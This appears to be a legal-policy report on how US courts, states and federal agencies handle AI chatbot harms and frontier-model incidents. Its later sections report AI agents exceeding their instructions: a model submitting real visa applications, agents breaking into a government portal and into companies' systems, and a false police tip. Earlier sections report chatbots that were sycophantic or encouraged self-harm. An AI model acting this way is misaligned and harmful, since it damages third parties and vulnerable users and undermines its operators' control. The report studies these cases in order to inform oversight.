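Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one based on *Game of Thrones*, before his suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Florida had no law on companion chatbots, so *Garcia v. Character Technologies* relied on general injury and consumer law, as most later cases have.

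Defective design is usually the main claim. The plaintiff argues that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its dangers outweighed its benefits and a safer design was available. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's suicide, gave an example of a safer design. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a design feature, a memory function that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

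A failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if the design is reasonable. A power saw has to be sharp, but its maker still has to warn users about the danger. This kind of claim puts less pressure on companies to change a design, because they can quickly add a warning instead.

Negligence claims concern the company's conduct. The seven suits of November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, then one of its main models, too early. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that the company had ignored internal warnings that the model was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users.

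Attorneys general tend to prefer deception claims because they need to show only that the company's statements about safety were likely to mislead people, not that a chatbot killed anyone. Private plaintiffs often add a consumer-law claim, as the Raines did under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, mainly on First Amendment grounds. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the company argued that courts had consistently rejected negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. Character.AI also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech, whether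 or not a chatbot has rights of its own.

Conway let most of the case go ahead on May 21, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech, as Futurism noted. She dismissed some claims, including one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

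Conway allowed the product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. That distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for a chatbot trained to be affectionate, because users experience that design choice only through the chatbot's words.

Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE 2025) told the court that people now widely use AI to communicate and create knowledge, so denying protection to its output could have wide effects. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that Conway got the question wrong. The critics have a good point about listeners. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing the governor, it would be strange for the First Amendment not to apply because no human wrote the criticism. But even if courts agree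 that a chatbot's output is speech, they could still let families sue over features such as age checks and emergency alerts.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on confidential terms, so no appeals court will review the ruling. According to AEI, Garcia had wanted an order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked. Other companies can't see whether the settlement requires any design changes, as they could with an FTC consent order.

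The ruling did matter for companies that supply technology to others. Conway let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly helping to develop Character.AI (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Associated Press). If other judges agree, a developer might be liable for a death involving an app that another company runs.

### Who wrote the reply?

A company loses the protection of Section 230 if it was even partly responsible for creating the disputed content. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it played no part in ChatGPT's replies, because the model produces the sentences that users read. It could say that the model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's prompt, but those particular sentences did not exist before. Character.AI has a slightly better argument because its users create many of the characters, but the model still writes what those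 characters say to children.

*Garcia* did not settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots, because the company's motion had relied on free speech. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. An appeals court ruling would carry more weight.

Social media cases suggest how judges may treat lawsuits over chatbot design. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl has let plaintiffs sue over a platform's design as long as they don't try to hold the company liable for allowing harmful posts to exist, according to Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. When Meta raised Section 230 again in one of those cases, Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026) referred the company to an 89-page ruling she had already issued. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and Google liable for negligence over young people's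 social media addiction and awarded a combined $381 million. If Section 230 doesn't protect the design of a site full of users' posts, it is even less likely to protect a chatbot.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Causation is probably a stronger defense. In November 2025 OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

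Under California law, the Raines generally need to show only that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that ChatGPT was the only cause. They also have a written record of the conversations, which families in suicide cases seldom have. In one conversation, ChatGPT replied, "I won't try to talk you out of your feelings", according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's best fact is that ChatGPT suggested getting help 100 times, but even that could support the family's case, because a jury may wonder why the system kept the conversation going.

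Other cases will depend on subtler evidence. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, blames ChatGPT for persuading his 15-year-old son Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A jury would have to decide whether this shows that the chatbot fed Mathias's obsession or that he was a thoughtful teenager exploring it.

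Judges have barely tested any of this. When a company asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so a family whose case survives that stage may still be unable to prove it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like Garcia's could give plaintiffs false hope.

### Where the OpenAI cases stand

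In early 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 California cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*. He paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle disputes common to all the cases, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. But *Raine*, one of the cases furthest along at the time, had to wait for the others.

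On October 14, 2026, the organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, including Habib's, and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A separate class action, filed in federal court the day before, concerns children's data. As of early December, there was no sign of a verdict in *Raine*.

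Many of the people in these cases were adults. The request for coordination discussed eight cases, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a perfect age check would have protected at most two of the five.

### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

Some lawsuits allege harm to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Adams's heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported.

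OpenAI tried to halt a federal suit over the same events, arguing that state courts were already dealing with them. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that a design encouraging a user to harm others isn't necessarily the same defect as one encouraging self-harm. Plaintiffs may therefore have to prove a separate design failure for each kind of harm.

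The families suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make a claim that bears more directly on frontier risk. They say the company was negligent because it did not report the shooter to the authorities, even though her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Since a 1976 case, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. If courts extend a similar duty to AI developers, it could cover a user who is planning a biological attack. The duty would still depend on the developer noticing the user, so it might give some companies a reason to look less closely.

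The widow of one of the two men killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI. PPC Land reported that the gunman had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, which allegedly told him when the student union was busiest. OpenAI can argue that the gunman's own crime caused the deaths. Courts often accept that kind of argument, but not when the defendant should have foreseen the crime.

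The woman suing as Doe got a faster result. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep her alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account. A court can act within days when the request concerns one account and one person in danger, but asking it to order the redesign of a model used by hundreds of millions of people is a much larger request.

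### The states go to court

In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over a chatbot when it sued Character.AI. The state criticized the service's human-like design, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) predicted that other states would bring similar suits.

Florida followed on June 1 with its ten-count suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines nearly all the theories that families had used. The state argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, that OpenAI never warned them, and that the company's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" was false.

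Two of Florida's arguments are more unusual. The state treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language as deception because they suggest the product has human characteristics. That theory could apply to almost every chatbot on the market, and a company could not fully address it without changing how its model talks. In its design-defect claim, Florida also cites OpenAI's own statements that the technology could cause human extinction, and weighs that danger against ChatGPT's benefits. It is hard to imagine a local jury doing that calculation, but plaintiffs can still bring a company's public warnings about frontier risk into a product-liability case.

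Altman is a defendant because Florida says he personally chose which features to release and rushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. According to PPC Land, the state alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to about a week so that it could launch a day before a Google announcement. A chief executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to delay a release than one whose company would pay.

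Florida wants fines of up to $10,000 per willful violation and says ChatGPT has millions of users there. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the fines could reach $10 billion, though a judge could count far fewer violations. Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Those orders would be fairly easy to write, but an order against offering a product "without adequate safety testing" would be harder to enforce, for much the same reason that the FTC's order against LabMD failed.

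On June 12 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The states asked about advertising, sycophancy, and the treatment of children and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers and their complaints share long passages, but each filed in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They also accuse it of giving dangerous medical advice, building emotional dependence to keep people talking, and collecting children's data without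 proper consent. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

The states were partly copying their own cases against Meta, which had agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives the figure as $16.7 billion.

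Arkansas is suing OpenAI under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's and teenagers' online privacy. It seeks $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, damages, and refunds for users. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes two much bolder requests: a halt to tests of OpenAI's most capable models until independent monitors have approved its safeguards, and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI first demonstrates that they will respect human values. Neither request has much to do with a teenager's conversations. Florida made a similar request in September, when it asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development during its case.

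OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lacked, though no system could be perfect. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a fair criticism of setting standards through lawsuits. Even for OpenAI alone, nine state courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

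A statute at least applies to every company that offers the same kind of product. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. The laws are similar, but California's gives minors more protection and lets injured users sue.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and always for known minors | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation |
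| Suicide and self-harm | Company must have and publish a protocol, including referrals to crisis services | Company must have a protocol for detecting the risk and referring users |
| Known minors | Break reminders every three hours, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | No separate rules |
| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and protocols | None |
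| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Most of these duties concern only the app. A company can display a reminder every three hours without changing the model, and can often meet the self-harm rules with software that scans the conversation and shows a hotline number. California's rule on sexual material comes a little closer to regulating the model itself, because retraining the model is one way to comply, though a company can also filter the model's output or instruct it to refuse.

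The self-harm duty may be weak. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, the chatbot had already made many of the referrals the laws require. California's law could require more because it refers to "preventing" suicidal content, but a court would have to decide how much prevention is enough.

SB 243 applies to the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public. OpenAI operates ChatGPT, which probably counts as a companion chatbot when it can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. But if a start-up builds a companion app on an OpenAI model, the duties fall on the start-up. The model's developer would face pressure only from its customers or from a claim like Garcia's against Google.

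California nearly enacted a law that would have reached models more directly, by requiring companies to show that their models lacked certain capabilities. When Attorney General Bonta endorsed the LEAD for Kids Act, his office explained that it would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or holding sexually explicit conversations, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he worried that it could amount to a total ban on children using chatbots. His concern was reasonable, since nobody can show that a current language model is incapable of saying a particular thing.

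In early 2026 Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws that take effect in January 2027. Both restrict tactics for keeping minors talking, such as simulating distress when a child tries to leave. To comply, a company has to change what the chatbot tends to say, through its instructions or its training. Adding a hotline notice isn't enough. Both laws also let injured people sue.

These statutes could also strengthen ordinary injury suits. Four of the eight cases in the California coordination request relied on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. Future plaintiffs will be able to cite a law written for chatbots.

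### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes and what happened shortly before each one.

| Date | Change | Mainly affects | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a suicide-hotline notice and stricter settings for minors | App and model | Garcia sues the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Model | Texas families sue |
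| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an overly flattering GPT-4o update | Model | Users complain and mock it online |
| August 2025 | Meta starts training its chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers | Model | Press report on its internal rules |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | App | The Raines sue, and the FTC begins its study |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | App | Several lawsuits, and SB 243 becomes law |
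| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | App | Seven more suits, and SB 243 takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Model | California coordinates the lawsuits |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with more safeguards and parental controls | App and model | Florida sues, and 42 states send a subpoena |

Publicity alone can change a model quickly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, four months before the Raines filed their suit. Florida's complaint quotes the company's later admission that the update had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Meta also acted about two weeks after the press report, although by then it had received a Senate inquiry and the letter from 44 attorneys general.

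Lawsuits probably contributed more to Character.AI's decision about minors. That decision was the most costly change in the table, because teenagers were an important part of the service's audience. SB 243 doesn't explain the decision, since it lets minors use companion chatbots with safeguards. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing Garcia's lawsuit, which Conway had allowed to continue five months earlier, and several similar ones.

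The effect of a suit is hard to separate from the effect of its publicity. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, before any judge had considered the case. Some of them may have been in the works already. But OpenAI had known for months that people in distress were using ChatGPT, so the timing was probably not a coincidence.

The statutes explain less of the change in chatbot design than the lawsuits do. California's rules for minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. OpenAI still began to estimate users' ages, presumably because it was more worried about lawsuits and its reputation. The break reminder is the design change most likely to have come from a statute. OpenAI introduced one in August 2025, after New York had passed its law but before the law took effect.

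No companion-chatbot law in force at the time required any of the model changes in the table. Lawsuits and bad publicity came before nearly all of them, including those that made models less flattering or more careful with teenagers. The changes improved how models treat vulnerable users but did much less to reduce frontier risk, because a measure like an age check doesn't reduce a model's ability to hack.

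Statutes matter more for keeping safeguards in place. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs. His parents accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to keep users engaged, according to PPC Land (2026). A company that adds a safeguard during a scandal can drop it when the public loses interest, unless the law requires it.

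## What other federal agencies can already order

The FTC, the courts and the chatbot laws mostly deal with products already in use. Some other federal agencies can do more. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market until its maker shows that it works, and the road-safety regulator can make companies report crashes within days. But each agency covers one field, and a general-purpose model doesn't fall within any of those fields. The government's national-security powers come closer to covering frontier models, though the Trump administration has dropped some of their most relevant uses.

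### The FCC and the cloned voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person who answers. In February 2024, prompted by the fake Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that a cloned voice counts as artificial, however real it sounds. People who receive an illegal call can sue for at least $500.

The FCC punished the robocall under a different law, which bans disguising the caller's number. In September 2024 it fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges the following June, and he said he wouldn't pay the FCC's fine. The man who made the recording said he had used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The FCC regulates calls and phone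 companies, so it had little authority over ElevenLabs.

The FCC's 2024 ruling is also less secure than it was. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case about junk faxes, that trial judges hearing private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could now decide that the law doesn't cover AI voices, although its reference to an "artificial" voice makes that unlikely.

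### The SEC and the AI that investors paid for

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought its first cases over false claims about AI in March 2024, against two investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that its algorithm used their spending and social media data to choose investments, but the algorithm had never done so. Delphia paid $225,000 and the other firm, Global Predictions, paid $175,000.

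These are deception cases much like the FTC's, and the SEC kept bringing them after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers had been completing them by hand.

Securities law imposes more duties on companies that sell shares to the public, which must describe the main risks to their business. This now matters for frontier models because Anthropic went public in November 2026. But the SEC's test is whether information matters to investors, so a near miss that causes the company no financial loss may not count, even if it worries others. In 2023 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four business days of deciding that they are material. The rule covers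 threats to the company's own systems, so a developer might not have to report that its agent broke into someone else's.

### The FDA and approval before sale

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first such device allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, and the FDA saw the results before the program could be sold. The program correctly flagged about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

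Most AI devices face an easier test, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices across all routes.

The FDA also has a partial solution for software that keeps changing. Since 2022, the law has let a company submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking approval again. This works well when the developer knows roughly what an update will do, but the developer of a frontier model often finds out what a new version can do only after training it.

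The FDA reviews only products that their makers intend for medical use, which leaves a bigger gap. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The same month the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions. A chatbot that answers questions about every disease can therefore avoid the federal review that a narrow eye-screening program gets, if its maker is careful about what it claims.

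### NHTSA and the robotaxi

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its general power to investigate defects, without needing a new law from Congress.

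On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 cars that November and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000.

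Without the reporting order, Cruise would have had no federal report to falsify, and leaving out the worst part of the crash might have had no consequences for the company. Still, it was California's motor vehicle department that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks after the crash, by suspending permits of a kind NHTSA doesn't issue.

The Trump administration kept the reporting order but loosened it in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some minor ones. Recalls also continue, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis after some drove past stopped school buses. Waymo could fix them all with an update, and a developer could do the same with a model that people use only through its servers.

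### How the four compare

| | FCC | SEC | FDA | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows most about | Phone networks | Companies' finances | Medical evidence | Vehicles |
| Approval before sale | None for AI voices | None for AI products | Yes, for many devices | No |
| Incident reports | None for AI voices | If material to investors | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Crashes involving automated driving |
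| Power to stop a product | Can act against callers and phone companies | Can stop false claims | Can refuse approval or order a recall | Can order a recall |

The FDA has the strongest powers, but NHTSA's reporting order is the easiest to copy, because NHTSA created a compulsory reporting system using an old power to investigate. NHTSA still needed that power to issue the order, and no agency has a similar one written for general-purpose models.

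The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, has more expertise in frontier models than any of these four agencies, but it can't order a developer to do anything. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Independence matters because a testing body is most useful when it can say a model is unsafe even if both the developer and the president want to hear that it is safe.

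### Powers meant for national security

In its 2024 survey, the Institute for Law & AI asked whether the government could use existing powers to track and license the chips that developers use to train frontier models, the training itself, and the release of the finished model. It concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new statute, and it thought a president shouldn't create one without Congress anyway. It then ranked the existing powers that could support part of such a system. The table lists the top five in order.

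| Power | What it could do | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report to the government, and steer chips and contracts | Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 |
| Export controls | Require a license to send chips or models abroad | Biden's Commerce Department added some model weights in January 2025, and Trump's dropped the rule that May |
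| Emergency economic powers | Restrict dealings with foreigners | The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that they don't authorize tariffs |
| Funding conditions | Put safety rules into federal contracts | Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to buy only ideologically neutral language models |
| FTC consumer protection | Settlements with safety terms, and industry studies | A study of companion chatbots is under way |

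The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president wide powers over industry. Biden's 2023 order used a section that lets the government demand information to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, security and red-teaming results. Commerce was collecting those reports by the end of January 2024, so for about a year the United States had a compulsory federal reporting system for frontier developers. Critics said the act was about production and couldn't restrict anyone, an argument the institute thought legally dubious. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

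Under other parts of the act, the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its safety requirements, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The institute considered this very unlikely, because no president had used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act can also protect companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Rival labs could use that protection to agree on shared safety standards or a slower pace of training.

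The act expires unless Congress renews it. When the institute wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2025. It was still available to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2026, when he threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models with fewer restrictions.

The Commerce Department can restrict a particular export immediately by sending the company a letter that requires a license, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022 over chips bound for China and Russia. Models are harder to control than chips because the rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, including open models. If Commerce tried to close that gap, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since courts in the 1990s struck down limits on publishing encryption code. The institute thought the government might have a better case with model weights, the numbers that training produces, because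 people can't read them as they can read source code.

Biden's officials tested part of this idea in their last week in office with a rule that added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would have protected weights from foreign rivals, but it would not have addressed a developer running its model unsafely in the United States.

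The emergency economic powers have a similar limit, because they apply only to dealings with a foreign country or its nationals. Biden wanted to use them to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who might be training powerful models, but Commerce had not finished the rule when he left office. The Supreme Court's tariff decision doesn't prevent such a rule, but it suggests that judges will check whether Congress granted the power a president claims.

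Funding conditions can apply to conduct inside the United States, and courts usually defer to the president on the terms of federal contracts. The institute suggested that contracts could ban the release of any sufficiently advanced model without a safety review. They could also bar contractors from dealing with companies that ignored the rule. A lab could escape the ban by giving up government money, but losing its business with federal contractors would make that expensive.

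### The Super Intelligence Force

The incidents of 2026 led the administration to create a Super Intelligence Force. Trump named its leaders on October 4, days after ordering agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries as members.

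The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities is due 120 days later, around February 12, 2027. The members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

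By then the Force had its first case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that delays and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is designing the system labs will use to report incidents.

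The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published guidance on what to report. They defined a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's safeguards. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Near misses have a separate category. The federal definition is much broader than the one in California's SB 53, which requires a loss of control to cause death or injury. The visa applications would probably meet it, and the Hugging Face break-in almost certainly would. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

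The federal guidance has a good definition, but it is voluntary, and the definition that large developers have to follow is poor.

### What would make the demand binding

No broad American law requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, so companies decide for themselves whether and when to do so (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government health statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked nearly two months later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met the state laws' definition of a reportable incident.

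A duty to report incidents works only if someone has the legal power to punish companies that refuse, so a task force can't solve the problem just by announcing one. NHTSA had that power when it ordered carmakers to report crashes, and Biden's Commerce Department claimed it under the Defense Production Act. The FTC can order companies to answer questions. An agency can also make reporting a term of its contracts. A company that publicly promises to report incidents and then hides one may have deceived its customers.

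The Force's leaders control some of these powers in their day jobs. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when Trump appointed him, and Michael's department is a customer that AI companies want to keep. A lab that ignored the Force would take a real risk, even though it would break no law. But this kind of threat is unpredictable, because a company can't look up what it has to report, how quickly, or what the penalty is, and officials can be lenient with a lab they like.

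"Immediately" is also less clear than it sounds. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew, so a reporting deadline would have made little difference, and a rule requiring good monitoring would have helped more.

In November the Force apparently changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* cites an unnamed official who said the Force had urged agencies to limit, for 12 months or longer, the liability of companies that report serious incidents. There is a good argument for this, since a candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer pointed out that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

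Aviation has done something similar since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This works because the FAA has penalties to waive. Most federal agencies have less to offer, because they have no clear penalty for a lab whose agent escapes. They also can't waive anyone else's claims. California has already quoted one of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures in its lawsuit, and a federal promise of leniency would not have prevented that.

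On December 3 the Force and the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to hire auditors, publish a process for stopping models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, and draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Independent board committees are to meet by January 31, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, but the dates help a little because a missed deadline is easier to notice than a vague promise that goes unfulfilled. The deadlines do not apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign.

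### Procurement as leverage

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much power the government has as a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials normally use that kind of label for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary tamper with equipment. The designation bars a company from defense contracts and can stop other contractors from using its products in military work.

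Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

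No sector agency has put pressure on a frontier developer comparable to the Pentagon's, which required no new statute. But the Pentagon was punishing a company for insisting on limits, and the majority's reasoning could trouble anyone who wants developers to keep control of their models after release. A later administration could instead make incident reports and outside testing a condition of federal contracts. That would bind only the labs that want the government as a customer, and only for as long as the president wants it enforced.

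## Can these powers reach a model before its release?

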